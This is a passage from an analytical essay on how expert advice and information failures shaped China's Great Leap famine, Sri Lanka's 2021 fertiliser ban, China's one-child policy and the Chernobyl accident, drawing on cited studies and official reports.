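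An and colleagues trace this diversion of labour to a false premise borrowed from Soviet economics, that large collective farms would be far more productive than family ones. Grain output had risen from 1953 to 1957 while the government was collectivising farms, and the planners thought collectivisation had caused the rise. They therefore expected collectives to need fewer workers, so that moving peasants into industry would reduce food production only slightly. This economic mistake probably did more damage than any of the advice about seeds or soil.

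### How a smaller harvest became a famine

Meng and colleagues calculate that after the state took its share of the 1959 harvest, the countryside still held enough grain for about 2,329 calories per person per day. They put the amount needed to avoid mass deaths at 804 calories. That seems very low for people doing farm work, and some of the grain had to be saved for seed, but the supply was nearly three times that amount. The grain must therefore have been distributed very unevenly. Death rates were also higher in provinces that grew more grain per person, the reverse of what a simple crop failure would produce.

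They attribute the famine to the way the state collected grain. It set each district's quota in advance, using harvest figures that were usually at least two years old, and could not easily change it afterwards. For example, officials might expect a district to harvest 100 tonnes and set its quota at 30. If the district harvests only 80, it hands over 30 and keeps 50. Its people need 60, so they go hungry although they grew more than enough. A quota of 30 per cent of the actual harvest would have left them 56 tonnes, which is still too little. To leave them enough, the state would have had to cut the quota to 20 tonnes. If local leaders had boasted of a coming harvest of 120 tonnes and the state had raised the quota to 50, the district would have kept only 30 tonnes, half of what it needed.

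Meng and colleagues use a second example to explain why the best farmland could suffer most. Two farming regions and a city each need 100 tonnes of food. The government sets quotas to give all three the same expected amount, given a one-in-five chance of a bad year in which both harvests are 20 per cent smaller.

| | Normal harvest | Bad harvest | Quota | Food left in a bad year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
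| Rich region | 250 | 200 | 106 | 94 |
| Poor region | 170 | 136 | 29 | 107 |
| City | 0 | 0 | receives 134 | 134 |

In the bad year the country grows 336 tonnes and needs only 300, yet people in the rich region go short because their harvest falls by 50 tonnes, compared with 34 in the poor region, and their quota does not change.

To test this, the researchers estimated what the government would have expected each province to harvest and subtracted what it probably harvested. Deaths rose with the gap. They conclude that inflexible quotas account for 32 to 43 per cent of famine deaths, depending on what else they allow for. The range is rough because they reconstructed the expected harvests themselves rather than using the government's actual targets. The mechanism does not require anyone to lie or wish harm, so an honest AI planner that relied on two-year-old data and could not revise its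 orders would make the same mistake.

Politics made the quotas harsher. In *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, the economists James Kung and Shuo Chen (2011) compared provinces according to their leaders' rank in the party. Alternate members of the Central Committee, who could still hope for promotion to full membership, took more grain from their provinces than full members did. Meng and colleagues report Kung and Chen's finding that the alternate members' radicalism explains about 16 per cent of famine deaths. The comparison is a good test of career pressure because both groups had the same scientific advice and the same orders from Beijing.

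Hunger then reduced the next harvest. Peasants who had eaten their seed grain and could barely walk planted less and worked more slowly. Li and Yang (2005), in *The Great Leap Forward*, attribute 61 per cent of the fall in grain output to excessive procurement together with the diversion of labour and other resources to industry. They estimated how much each province's output depended on its inputs, including how well fed its workers were, and then calculated how much of the fall each change would explain. Their 2001 draft, which already set out this method, gave over 80 per cent for the same two causes, so the exact share depends heavily on how researchers set up the calculation.

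| Study | Cause | Share explained |
|---|---|---|
| Li and Yang | Resource diversion and excessive procurement | 61% of the fall in grain output |
| Frank and colleagues | Killing sparrows | 19.6% of the fall in crop yields |
| Meng and colleagues | Inflexible grain quotas | 32–43% of famine deaths |
| Kung and Chen | Radical provincial leaders | About 16% of famine deaths |

These shares can't be added together, because two concern crops and two concern deaths, and because the causes overlap, since ambitious officials did their damage largely through procurement. None of the four studies estimates the effect of close planting or deep ploughing, so they can't show how many people Lysenko's ideas killed. Two million deaths from the sparrow campaign would be roughly 4 to 12 per cent of the total, depending on which death toll is right, which is less than the campaign's share of the crop loss.

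### What the leaders believed

Late in 1958 China's leaders probably believed that the country had more grain than it could eat. The party's Central Committee reported a harvest of 375 million tonnes, twice the previous year's, when the true figure was around 200 million. *The Great Famine*, a narrative history, says the leadership as a whole believed the reported total, which it had added up from local officials' reports after the Leap wrecked the statistical service. Mao began to wonder what to do with the surplus. China roughly doubled its grain exports between 1957 and 1959, and in 1959 it sowed about 9 per cent less land with grain. The reduced sowing suggests that the belief was sincere, because even a government callous enough to export food during a shortage would have no reason to grow less.

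The sparrow study may offer more evidence that the state was sincere. Frank and colleagues found that the state took a larger share of the crop from the counties that had lost the most sparrows. This could mean that it raised quotas there because it expected better harvests, but the share also rises when a quota stays the same and the harvest shrinks.

Dikötter argues that leaders knew people were dying and continued their policies anyway. His most quoted evidence is Mao's remark at a meeting in Shanghai in March 1959 that it was better to let half the people die so that the other half could eat their fill. The historian Anthony Garnaut replied in 2013 that Mao was talking about industrial projects, and wanted to cancel half of them because there was not enough material to finish them all. That reading fits the context, a discussion of the industrial plan, and it makes the remark poor evidence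 that Mao was willing to let peasants starve.

Even without that remark, there is evidence that leaders had been warned. Mao himself had cautioned party members in 1957 against repeating Stalin's mistake of taking too much grain. In July 1959, before the state collected that autumn's crop, Peng told him of the danger of famine. Meng and colleagues think that believing Peng could have led the government to lower the quotas and save lives, though they allow that other leaders may have been genuinely over-optimistic. Many blamed any shortfall on weak enforcement of collective farming, so they treated evidence against the policy as a reason to enforce it more strictly.

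After Peng's dismissal, it became dangerous to report honestly. In Sichuan, one of the worst-hit provinces, officials punished people who said that peasants were short of food, according to *Green Wheat, Yellow Rapeseed*, Dong Fu's Chinese history of the famine there. The provincial party chief, Li Jingquan, had won Mao's favour by sending large amounts of grain to other provinces, and had joined the Politburo in 1958. Dong dates more than half of all the Leap's deaths to the winter and spring after Peng's fall.

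Part of the harm also came from a deliberate choice about who would eat first. *The Grain Problem in the Great Leap Forward*, an article in Chinese, quotes Liu Shaoqi, then China's head of state, explaining in 1962 that if peasants ate their fill before the state bought grain, nothing would be left for workers, teachers and scientists, and industrialisation would fail. Better farming advice would not have changed that priority, though a larger harvest would have made it less deadly.

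The error looks sincere in 1958 but much less so from mid-1959, when leaders had been warned and chose not to check. Mao could still accept correction on some subjects. In November 1959, a few months after the fall of Peng, who had challenged the Leap itself, the party secretary of the Chinese Academy of Sciences sent Mao a report on what sparrows eat. The report challenged only a belief about birds, and by March 1960 Mao had called off the sparrow killing and put bedbugs on the list of pests instead.

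The state had also corrected excessive procurement before. In 1954–55 it took about 3.5 million tonnes too much grain, the countryside went hungry, and the state lowered procurement for the next two years. By 1959 it was less able to detect such a mistake. A purge in 1957 had removed many of the statisticians who estimated harvests, and Mao had cut meetings of the party's Standing Committee, the handful of men who made nearly all procurement decisions, from twice a week to six times a year.

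### Sri Lanka's fertiliser ban

Sri Lanka made a sudden, nationwide mistake in farm policy and reversed most of it within seven months. In April 2021 President Gotabaya Rajapaksa announced a ban on importing chemical fertilisers and pesticides, so that the whole country would farm organically. He had promised in his 2019 election campaign to make the change over ten years. He cited farmers' health as a reason, but the government was also running out of foreign currency to pay for imports, so his motives were probably mixed. Agricultural scientists soon warned that the country had far too little organic fertiliser and that yields would fall.

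Farmers protested through the summer and autumn, newspapers reported the protests, and the government lifted most of the ban in November. There was no famine, but the main rice harvest early in 2022 was still more than a third smaller than the year before. That year United Nations agencies estimated that 6.3 million people, over a quarter of the population, could not count on getting enough food, though the collapse of the currency was also a cause.

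The contrast with China fits Sen's claim that working democracies avoid famine, but it can't show that democracy was the cause. Sri Lanka was richer than China had been, it could buy rice abroad on foreign credit, and its government did not take a fixed quota from farmers whose crops had failed. Any of these differences might have prevented a famine under a dictator too. China's retreat in 1955 also shows that a one-party state without a free press could sometimes correct itself.

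Elections and newspapers did not stop Rajapaksa from imposing the ban on every farm at once, against expert advice and without a trial. They helped end it after farmers could see the damage, but by November most farmers had already planted the main rice crop.

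## How far did a mathematical model decide China's one-child policy?

China's leaders called for one child per couple in September 1980. No country had tried such a rule, and it would not soon be clear whether it was a mistake, so they could judge its long-term effects only from projections. The best-known projections came from Song Jian, who designed control systems for missiles. Historians disagree about whether he changed the leaders' minds or gave them a scientific argument for a rule they already wanted.

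### How a missile scientist took up population

Song had studied cybernetics, the theory of controlling machines and other systems through feedback, in the Soviet Union. In 1962 Qian Xuesen, who had estimated grain yields from sunlight during the Great Leap, recruited him to help set up China's first cybernetics laboratory, according to Wang Hongzhe's *Five Moments in the History of Chinese Cybernetics*. UC Irvine's *Of Population Projections and Projectiles* (2010) reports that sociology and demography barely survived Mao's rule, but most defence scientists could keep working. When the government wanted advice on population after Mao's death, Song had computers, political backing and prestige that few social scientists could match.

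Song found his method in Europe. The Dutch mathematician Geert Jan Olsder recalls in Waning's *How the Chinese one-child policy sprouted by chance at the UT* that he was showing Song round a university in Twente and had run out of things to say, so over a beer he described his group's research on how to correct the age structure of an imaginary island that nobody enters or leaves. The research was inspired by the Club of Rome, an international group whose 1972 report *The Limits to Growth* warned of collapse if population and industry kept growing. Olsder dates the meeting to 1975, but other accounts put it in 1978, the year Song began to model China's population.

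### The model

The method appears in Olsder and Strijbos's *Population Planning; a Distributed Time Optimal Control Problem*. It starts from one equation:

∂p/∂t + ∂p/∂r = −μ(r) p

Here t is the date, r is age, and p(t, r) is the number of people of age r at date t. The two terms on the left are the rates at which p changes with the date and with age, and μ(r) is the death rate at age r. The equation means that each age group gets a year older every year and loses only the people who die. If 20 million people are aged 30 and 0.2 per cent of them die within the year, 19.96 million will be aged 31 a year later.

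The equation also needs a supply of newborns. Olsder and Strijbos let the planner choose the number of births directly, while Song made it depend on fertility:

p(t, 0) = β(t) × ∫ k(r) h(r) p(t, r) dr

The left side is the number of babies born at date t. On the right, k(r) is the share of people aged r who are female, h(r) is the share of a typical woman's children that she has at that age, and the integral sums over all childbearing ages. β(t) is the total fertility rate, the number of children an average woman would have over her lifetime at current rates. In engineering, a control variable is a quantity that engineers can adjust, such as the angle of a missile's fin. Song made β the control variable, and *Population System Control* (1988), his book on the method, treats government policy as the means of setting it.

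A small example shows how strongly this variable affects population size. Suppose a village of 1,000 people has 600 aged under 30, 300 aged 30 to 59 and 100 who are older, roughly the age distribution of China in 1980. For simplicity, assume everyone lives to 90, half of each generation is female, and people have their children at 30. At one child per woman, the 600 young people have 300 children. Those 300 have 150, and the 150 have 75, so each generation is half the size of the one before.

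| Years from start | One child per woman | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30 | 1,200 | 1,500 | 1,800 |
| 60 | 1,050 | 1,800 | 2,850 |
| 90 | 525 | 1,800 | 4,275 |

Even at one child per woman, the village grows for the first 30 years, because the large young generation is still alive and few people are old enough to die. After 60 years it has about as many people as at the start, but 600 of them are over 60 and only 300 are aged 30 to 59.

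Song's projections for the whole country followed the same logic. He calculated that if women went on having three children each, China would have more than 3 billion people by 2050 (Goodkind 2017, *The Astonishing Population Averted by China's Birth Restrictions*) and 4.3 billion by 2080 (Wang, Cai and colleagues 2018, *Is Demography Just a Numerical Exercise?*). Song's arithmetic is sound, since the village in the table also grows a little more than fourfold in 90 years.

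### Where the inputs were weak

Song took the figure of three children per woman from a 1975 survey. Better data later put fertility that year at about 3.6, and in 1985 he and a colleague claimed in a footnote that the difference had no effect on the projection. In the village, using 3.6 instead of 3 raises the final population from 4,275 to more than 6,500. Holding the rate constant was a bigger mistake, because fertility had fallen by half during the 1970s and there was no reason to expect it to stay at three for a century. If fertility had fallen to two, the village would have stopped growing at 1,800.

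His group also claimed that China's ideal population around 2080 would be 700 million or less, when the country already had nearly a billion people, and that only a fertility rate close to one child per woman would bring it down to that size. Whyte, Wang and Cai (2015) call the group's claims pseudo-scientific in *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy*. An equation of population growth can't determine an ideal population, because the ideal depends on how people will eat, farm and use water a hundred years later, and on how much hardship the present generation should bear for people not yet born.

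The Dutch paper had included a safeguard against an ageing population. Planners who only want to shrink the population as fast as possible can simply cut births to the final level at once and wait one lifetime. Olsder and Strijbos added the condition that people of working age must always make up at least a given share of the population, and in their main example births then fall in steps. A sudden cut raises the share of workers at first because there are fewer children, but decades later a small generation has to support a large retired one. China's leaders knew about this risk, but in their 1980 letter announcing the policy they assured party members that ageing would not set in for at least 40 years.

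The model represented families only as numbers. Olsder and Strijbos had said that they were leaving aside the social and political problems of managing a population. Anyone who used the mathematics to make policy had to account for those problems, and in the policy's first years Chinese officials misjudged even simple reactions. During the 1970s they had made couples wait until their mid-twenties to marry. Once each couple could have only one child, officials reasoned that the timing no longer mattered and let people marry younger. The average age at marriage fell by about two years, which helped to push fertility up in 1981 and 1982. When women who would have given birth in 1983 do so in 1981, births in 1981 rise even if nobody has more children overall. Song's equation could represent this change through h(r), but only if somebody had foreseen it.

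### The objection from the countryside

Liang Zhongtang, a scholar from the rural province of Shanxi, told officials at the time that many village families found having only one child unthinkable, according to Marketplace (2010). They had practical reasons. Even small children worked, and old people without children were usually the poorest in the village. Daughters normally moved to their husband's village and owed their first duty to his family, so parents whose only child was a girl might have nobody to look after them, as White (2016) explains in *China's Population Policy In Historical Context*. Hayek thought a central office would miss this kind of local knowledge, but Liang gave it to officials in person.

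In 1979 he proposed letting couples have two children if they married late and left a long gap between births. Later births reduce the number of people alive at any one time, because fewer generations overlap. In 1985 the demographer John Bongaarts and the anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh calculated that the plan could have kept China's population under the official target of 1.2 billion in 2000. In practice, the population might well have exceeded the target, since it passed 1.2 billion in the mid-1990s even with the one-child policy. But the calculation suggests that the target alone did not require a one-child limit.

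The government could also have compared the two rules before choosing. It later let Yicheng, a county in Shanxi, keep a two-child policy while most of the country had stricter limits, so it had the means to run such a trial.

### Did the projections change the decision?

Greenhalgh has made the fullest case that the model decided the policy. In *Science, Modernity, and the Making of China's One-Child Policy* (Greenhalgh, 2003), she traces the policy's core ideas to Western science rather than to communist repression. Her article *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005) argues that between 1978 and 1980 Song redefined population growth as a far more urgent problem, devised the solution of one child for nearly everyone, and persuaded the leaders that nothing else would work. Her book *Just one child* (Greenhalgh, 2008) follows him from a conference in Chengdu to a search for allies in Beijing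 and then to Zhongnanhai, the leaders' compound.

On this account, the leaders trusted Song mainly for his missile work, which had little to do with population. After the Cultural Revolution, they wanted policy to rest on science, and the scientists they knew to be competent were those who had built their missiles. Song's computer projection to 2080 also looked more precise than Liang's knowledge of villages, although its data were poor. White gives Song a smaller role but agrees that the scientists convinced Deng Xiaoping, China's leader from 1978, that a one-child limit was absolutely necessary.

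Whyte and his co-authors think the leaders were already moving toward such a policy. They point out that the state was forcing couples to limit births well before Song arrived. Mao had complained in 1957 that the country had plans for making cloth and steel but "no plan for producing humans". In the 1970s, officials enforced a campaign called "later, longer, fewer", which required late marriage, gaps of at least four years between births, and no more than two children in cities or three in the countryside. Some factories also had birth quotas.

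The leaders began considering a one-child rule in 1978, and the sociologist Martin Whyte and his co-authors name Chen Muhua, the official newly in charge of birth control, as a crucial advocate. Deng had promised to raise national income per head to $1,000 by 2000, a goal he later lowered to $800, and slower population growth would make the target easier to reach. Whyte concludes in *Modifying China's One-Child Policy* that Song's projections became the rationale the leaders "were looking for". Olsder also believes that China would have adopted the policy without his model, perhaps at another time or in a slightly different form.

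White traces the policy further back, calling it the logical outcome of Mao's idea that the state should plan births as it planned production. In *Population Governance in the PRC* (2007), Jacka reviews White's longer history and finds this explanation too simple, because an idea does not explain why leaders chose one version of it over another. White also stresses how united the leaders were, whereas the demographer Thomas Scharping documented years of disagreement among them. A scientist's projection is more likely to be decisive when leaders are divided, and Greenhalgh credits Song's science with breaking a political deadlock.

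The timing rules out the strongest version of Greenhalgh's thesis, that Song, a missile scientist, gave China's leaders the idea of restricting births, but he could still have had a large effect on how strict and how general the limit became. The leaders could have wanted lower fertility in 1978 and still settled for Liang's two-child plan. Their rejection of that plan doesn't show whether Song changed their minds, because leaders looking for an excuse to be strict would have rejected it, and so would leaders whom Song had convinced that it would end in disaster. Whyte and his co-authors acknowledge that the record of how the decision was made is still unclear.

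The answer affects how much good a better adviser could have done. If Song persuaded the leaders to adopt the one-child policy, an adviser who stressed that the fertility rate was already falling might have spared millions of families from it. If the leaders had already decided on the policy, they could have ignored that adviser and looked for another.

### What the policy did to families

The government aimed the rule at nearly all couples outside the ethnic minorities. Enforcement was at its worst in 1983, when doctors performed 14.4 million abortions and 20.7 million sterilisations. According to White, some women were forced onto trucks and taken to have abortions. Pressure to meet sterilisation targets also led officials to force the operation on women who had finished having children and were already using contraception.

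Villagers hid pregnancies, bribed officials and sometimes attacked them. Some killed or abandoned baby girls so they could try again for a son, and after the mid-1980s more of them aborted female fetuses. By 2010 about 118 boys were born in China for every 100 girls. Song's equation used the female share of the population, k(r), as an input. Planners could estimate this share from past data, but the policy changed it. A projection that kept the old share would have overestimated the number of future mothers.

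Resistance had some effect, and in 1984 the government began letting most rural couples have a second child if their first was a girl. Many families were still limited to one child, and the government was now officially telling parents that a daughter did not count as much as a son.

### How many births it prevented

Fertility fell from 5.8 children per woman in 1970 to about 2.7 or 2.8 at the end of the decade, before the one-child policy could have had any effect. Whyte and his co-authors calculate that at least 70 per cent of the decline since 1970 happened in the 1970s. After a brief drop in 1980, fertility rose and then fluctuated for most of the 1980s. It fell below two around 1991, when incomes were rising fast and the government had begun to deny promotion to local officials who missed their birth targets.

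Chinese officials have nevertheless said that the policy prevented 400 million births. The number goes back to a government study from the late 1990s, which drew a straight line through the birth rates of 1950 and 1970 and extended it to 1998. This gave a projected rate for 1998 of about 28 births per 1,000 people. The study counted the entire gap between projected and actual births as prevented births, for a total of 338 million. But in 16 countries that had birth rates like China's in 1970 and no compulsory limits, the average had fallen to about 22 by 1998. Officials later raised the total to 400 million and moved the starting date from 1970 to 1980, which credited the one-child policy with the results of the earlier campaign.

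Goodkind defends a number of that size. He estimates from other countries' experience that China had 360 to 520 million fewer people in 2015 than it would have had without any birth limits. The lower figure assumes that Chinese fertility would have followed Vietnam's, and the higher one uses the 16 countries his critics had chosen for comparison. He attributes 400 million of the 520 million to the one-child policy. Wang and colleagues reply that the 400 million figure is right only if fertility would have jumped from 2.8 to 4.6 in a single year without the policy. They also object that nobody expected China to abandon birth control altogether in 1980, so the policy should be compared with a milder one.

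On that comparison, the two sides' estimates are much closer. Goodkind thinks that without harsh enforcement over the last quarter-century, most mothers would have had two children, on average half a child more than they did. If about 10 million women reached the end of their childbearing years each year, that comes to 125 million births in 25 years, not counting those children's own children. He puts his critics' estimate for the one-child policy at about 100 million. Both figures are rough, but either is a better guide to the effect of choosing Song's plan over Liang's than 400 million is. If they are about right, economic growth and the earlier campaign would have caused much of the fall in births anyway. Thailand's fertility fell almost as fast without coercion.

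### A slow reversal

In 1980, the leaders had described the policy as an emergency measure that would last about 30 years. The 2000 census showed that fertility had fallen well below two children per woman, and in 2004 a group that included almost all of China's leading demographers proposed phasing the policy out. The birth-planning commission, which the government had created in 1981 to control births, refused to accept the census figures and warned that fertility would rebound. In 2006 its minister published the claim of 400 million prevented births. Wang and colleagues read this as an agency defending its own existence. In 2007 the national statistics bureau stopped deferring to the commission and published an estimate of 1.6 children per woman for 2005. The government ended the one-child policy only in 2015, 11 years after the demographers' proposal.

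China allowed two children from 2016 and three from 2021, when it also abolished the fines for extra births. According to the China Leadership Monitor, births rose to 18.5 million in 2016, fell to 15.2 million in 2018 and kept falling. They reached 7.92 million in 2025, according to Yi (2026) in *Can China reverse its demographic decline?*, just over half of the 14.33 million that forecasters had projected for that year when the policy ended. Fertility had fallen to about one child per woman by 2023, the rate Song had wanted, although no law required it by then. South Korea and Taiwan have rates at least as low and never had a one-child policy, so the policy can't be the only cause of China's low fertility.

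The government now treats low fertility as the emergency. It plans to spend an estimated 180 billion yuan (about $26 billion) in 2026 to encourage people to have children. In 2024 the United Nations projected that China would have about 630 million people in 2100, within the range Song's group had called ideal.

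## What Chernobyl's designers knew and its operators did not

At Chernobyl, an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, which probably helped to destroy the reactor. The first alarms came three seconds later. The designers had known for more than two years that a shutdown could briefly raise the reactor's power, but they had never worked out how large the rise could be. The operators did not know that it could happen. Better communication could have warned them, but someone would still have had to find out how large the rise could be.

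The fullest account is *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), known as INSAG-7, which the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group wrote for the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency. It includes two Soviet investigations from 1991, one by the nuclear regulator's commission, chaired by Nikolai Shteynberg, and one by a group that included the heads of the institutes responsible for the reactor.

### How the reactor worked

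A reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms. Each split releases two or three neutrons, and the reaction is steady when, on average, exactly one of them splits another atom. Slow neutrons split atoms much more readily than fast ones, so most reactors contain a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down. In most Western reactors, ordinary water is both the moderator and the coolant. If the water boils away, the neutrons stay fast and the reaction dies down.

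In the RBMK, the Soviet design at Chernobyl, graphite slowed the neutrons. Water flowed up through about 1,660 tubes in the graphite, cooled the fuel and boiled, and the steam drove the turbines. The water also absorbed some neutrons. When more of it turned to steam, it absorbed fewer, but the graphite kept slowing them, so the reaction sped up and made still more steam. Engineers call a steam bubble a void, and a reactor has a positive void coefficient if steam strengthens the reaction.

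The RBMK's void coefficient changed as the fuel aged. A new core held about 240 extra absorbers, and losing its water would have weakened the reaction. The designers let operators remove these absorbers over time to get more energy from the fuel, but removing them meant that losing water would strengthen the reaction instead. By April 1986, only one absorber was left in Chernobyl's Unit 4.

How fast power can rise depends on a small share of the neutrons. Reactivity measures how far a reaction is from steady, so a reactivity of 0.001 means that each generation of neutrons is about 0.1 per cent larger than the one before. Nearly all neutrons appear the instant an atom splits, but roughly one in 200 comes from the fragments, typically several seconds later. Engineers call this delayed share β. If reactivity is below β, the reaction can't keep growing without the delayed neutrons, which gives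 people and machines time to respond. Above β it no longer has to wait for them, and power grows roughly as follows:

power after t seconds = starting power × e^((ρ − β)t/ℓ)

Here ρ is the reactivity and ℓ is the time between generations, about a thousandth of a second in a graphite reactor. With β at 0.005, the formula gives:

| Reactivity | Growth in power in one second |
|---|---|
| 1.5β | 12 times |
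| 2β | 148 times |
| 3β | 22,000 times |

According to INSAG-7, losing all the water from a well-used RBMK core would raise reactivity by 4β to 5β. The designers had calculated that reactivity would rise at first but then fall below zero as the water disappeared, shutting the reactor down.

Operators controlled the reaction with 211 neutron-absorbing rods, most of which they lowered into the core from above. They also had to allow for xenon-135, a strong neutron absorber that keeps forming for hours after fuel atoms split. At steady high power, neutrons destroy xenon about as fast as it forms. When power drops, xenon accumulates, and operators have to pull rods out to keep the reaction going.

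The operating reactivity margin measured how much absorption the rods in the core provided, in units of standard rods. Twenty rods pushed halfway in might count as about ten. The rules required a margin of at least 26 to 30 rods at full power. Operators needed the chief engineer's permission to go below 26, and had to shut the reactor down at once if the margin fell to 15.

The control rods had a serious fault. Most had a length of graphite below the absorbing section, which kept water out of the channel when the rod was raised so that the water would not absorb neutrons needed for the reaction. When the rod was fully raised, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. As the rod started down, the graphite replaced that water. Because graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, the reaction at the bottom of the core sped up before the absorber had travelled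 far enough to stop it. The rods moved at 0.4 metres a second, so they took about three seconds to push out the water and 18 seconds to insert fully.

Engineers call an emergency shutdown a scram, and this fault the positive scram effect. Whether it was dangerous depended on how many rods were already partly in the core. After the accident, researchers calculated what a shutdown would do at different margins:

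| Margin | Effect of an emergency shutdown |
|---|---|
| About 30 rods | Strongly slows the reaction |
| About 15 rods | Removes less than β of reactivity in the first six seconds |
| 7 rods | Adds reactivity for the first eight seconds |

### The night of 25 to 26 April 1986

The test that ended in the explosion was meant to make the plant safer. According to Nuclear Engineering International, a reactor's turbine keeps spinning for a while after the reactor loses its electricity supply. Engineers wanted to use the spinning turbine's energy to shorten the time the cooling pumps would be without power. Unit 4 had entered service in December 1983 without passing this test.

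Operators began to reduce power at 01:06 on 25 April, with a margin of 31 rods. By 07:10 xenon had accumulated and the computer calculated a margin of 13.2 rods. The rules therefore required a shutdown, but the operators carried on. They had noted that the program was ignoring 12 automatic rods. They thought the limit existed to help them keep power even across the core, and did not know that the emergency shutdown also depended on it.

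At 14:00 the operators disconnected the emergency cooling system, as the test plan required. The grid controller in Kyiv then asked them to keep generating, so the reactor stayed at half power for another nine hours. Some of the xenon disappeared, and the margin had recovered to 26 by the time they resumed lowering the power at 23:10.

At 00:28 an operator switched from one automatic control system to another, and the reactor's heat output fell from about 500 megawatts to 30, compared with 3,200 at full power. Investigators never established why. Xenon accumulated again, and the operators pulled out more rods to bring the power back up. By about 01:00 they had it steady at 200 megawatts, far below the 700 in the test plan, and they decided to go ahead with the test. Low power made the reactor less stable, and its designers had not calculated the steam effect below half power. But no rule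 forbade running at that level, so the operators had some reason to think it was safe.

The operators also had poor information about the core at such low power. The automatic system that used detectors inside the core worked only above 10 per cent of full power, and the reactor was at 6 per cent. The operators relied largely on detectors outside the core, which could not show whether more power was coming from the top or the bottom.

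At 01:03 and 01:07 the operators started two extra cooling pumps, as the plan called for, which must have looked like a precaution. But the water was now entering the core only about 3°C below boiling point, so a small rise in power could fill the bottom of the core with steam. How much the pumps contributed is disputed. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the test, denied in Nuclear Engineering International that the high flow had brought the water closer to boiling, and the Shteynberg commission blamed the low power more.

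At 01:22:30 the computer recorded the state of the reactor. After the accident, engineers at another plant used this recording to calculate that the margin had been about eight rods. Nobody in the control room had that figure. The computer that calculated the margin was about 50 metres from the controls and needed 10 to 15 minutes to produce a result. The operator probably knew the margin was falling, but he didn't know how low it was or that a low margin could make a shutdown dangerous.

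The test began at 01:23:04, and for 36 seconds no reading required the operators to act. At 01:23:40 an operator pressed the emergency button, which sent the control rods into the core. Investigators could not establish why he pressed it, but he had good reason to expect it to stop the reaction. Three seconds later, alarms showed that power was too high and rising too fast, and after another six seconds a signal indicated that a fuel channel had burst. The designers had allowed for the steam from two burst channels, but more than two burst, and the steam lifted the reactor's 2,000-tonne cover and jammed the rods about halfway down.

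An AI system that had learned to run the reactor from its manual would have had no reason to avoid the emergency shutdown button. The case also exposes a weakness in the argument that engineering safeguards make honest mistakes manageable, because they do so only if their designers were right about how they would behave. Chernobyl's emergency shutdown was based on the same faulty understanding of the reactor as the operators' instructions.

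### The warnings of 1975 and 1983

In November 1975 an accident at the Leningrad plant, home of the first RBMK reactor, released radioactivity. Officials blamed a manufacturing fault in one fuel channel. The following year, a commission set up by the ministry responsible for the reactors examined their safety, and its recommendations suggest that its members suspected the design. Moscow's Kurchatov Institute, which was in charge of the reactor's science, argued for an additional, faster shutdown system to cope with the effect of steam. The commission asked for more calculations and experiments, but little came of its requests. Operators at Chernobyl never learned the real causes of the accident, or that the Leningrad staff had also been running with a margin well below 15 rods.

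Late in 1983, physicists starting up a new reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania found that lowering the control rods from the top could raise reactivity. The team starting up Chernobyl's Unit 4 found the same thing. On 23 December the Kurchatov Institute warned in a letter that an emergency shutdown at half power might add reactivity, and that a fuller analysis would probably reveal other dangerous situations. It proposed redesigning the rods and, until then, limiting how many rods operators could pull out completely.

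In February 1984, the chief designer's organisation wrote to every RBMK plant that it intended to set this limit at 150 rods. It never imposed the limit or changed the rods. INSAG-7 reports an apparently widespread view that the conditions in which the effect would matter would never occur. Someone at Chernobyl presumably received the letter, but the operating instructions stayed the same and nobody told the operators.

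Passing on the letter might not have been enough, because the designers had badly underestimated the effect. The Shteynberg commission worked out that the proposed limit would have allowed a margin of only three to five rods, lower than the margin on the night of the accident. Soviet computers and programs were poor, and engineers got the three-dimensional models they needed to calculate the reactor's behaviour only shortly before the explosion. An adviser who had read every file at the institute would therefore not have found the true size of the effect.

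But nobody needed to know the exact size of the effect to remove it. Keeping the rods at least 1.2 metres inside the core would have removed most of the water below them. Officials announced that step for RBMK reactors within six weeks of the explosion, but they could have taken it in 1984. So the problem seems to me to be both that the knowledge didn't reach the operators and that the designers didn't use it.

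Dyatlov went to prison for his part in the accident, so he had a strong motive to think the worst of the designers. Yet in *How it was* he concluded that they apparently knew about the fault but did not clearly understand it, because otherwise their inaction would be hard to explain. If he was right, they were sincere but negligent, since they had a written warning and did not follow it up. Their record resembles the long incubation that Turner found before other disasters. Physicists had described the dangerous interaction in a letter, which makes it harder to call the accident unforeseeable, as Perrow's theory would.

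### How the blame shifted

Five days after the explosion, V. P. Volkov, who led a group on RBMK safety at the Kurchatov Institute, told its director, Anatoly Aleksandrov, that the rods and the steam effect had caused it. He then wrote to the country's leaders. In June, Aleksandrov chaired two official meetings that reduced the causes to staff errors. In August, a Soviet delegation presented that account at an international meeting in Vienna without mentioning the fault in the rods.

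INSAG had little else to go on when it wrote the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), known as INSAG-1. It found the Soviet explanation plausible, though it warned that some details would probably turn out to be wrong. Six years later it withdrew or changed several of the charges:

| Charge against the operators in 1986 | INSAG's view in 1992 |
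|---|---|
| They broke a rule against running below 700 megawatts | There was no such rule |
| They blocked an automatic shutdown that would have saved the reactor | The rules allowed this, and the shutdown might have destroyed the reactor sooner |
| They disconnected the emergency cooling system | The chief engineer had approved it, and it did not affect the accident |
| They let the margin fall too low | They did, and it was more dangerous than INSAG had realised |

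INSAG still thought the operators had acted badly. When they could not reach the planned power, they changed the test on the spot instead of stopping to think. Dörner saw the same failing in the poorer governors of his simulated town. But a psychological study found the staff comparable to those at other Soviet nuclear plants. The Shteynberg commission also described how a reactor could have reached a similar state under the existing rules. After an automatic cut from full power to 200 or 300 megawatts, xenon could have brought the margin below 15 rods in about an hour, and any attempt to shut down might then have ended the same way.

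Shteynberg had worked at Chernobyl, which may have made him sympathetic to its staff. But the evidence for the fault in the rods does not depend on him, because the group that included the heads of the responsible institutes accepted it too. It is still uncertain whether the rods were enough to cause the explosion. In that group's three computer models, power rose to between 3.5 and 80 times its starting level, and none reproduced the alarms that went off three seconds after the operator pressed the button. INSAG concluded that the rods were probably decisive, but that nobody knew for certain what had started the surge.

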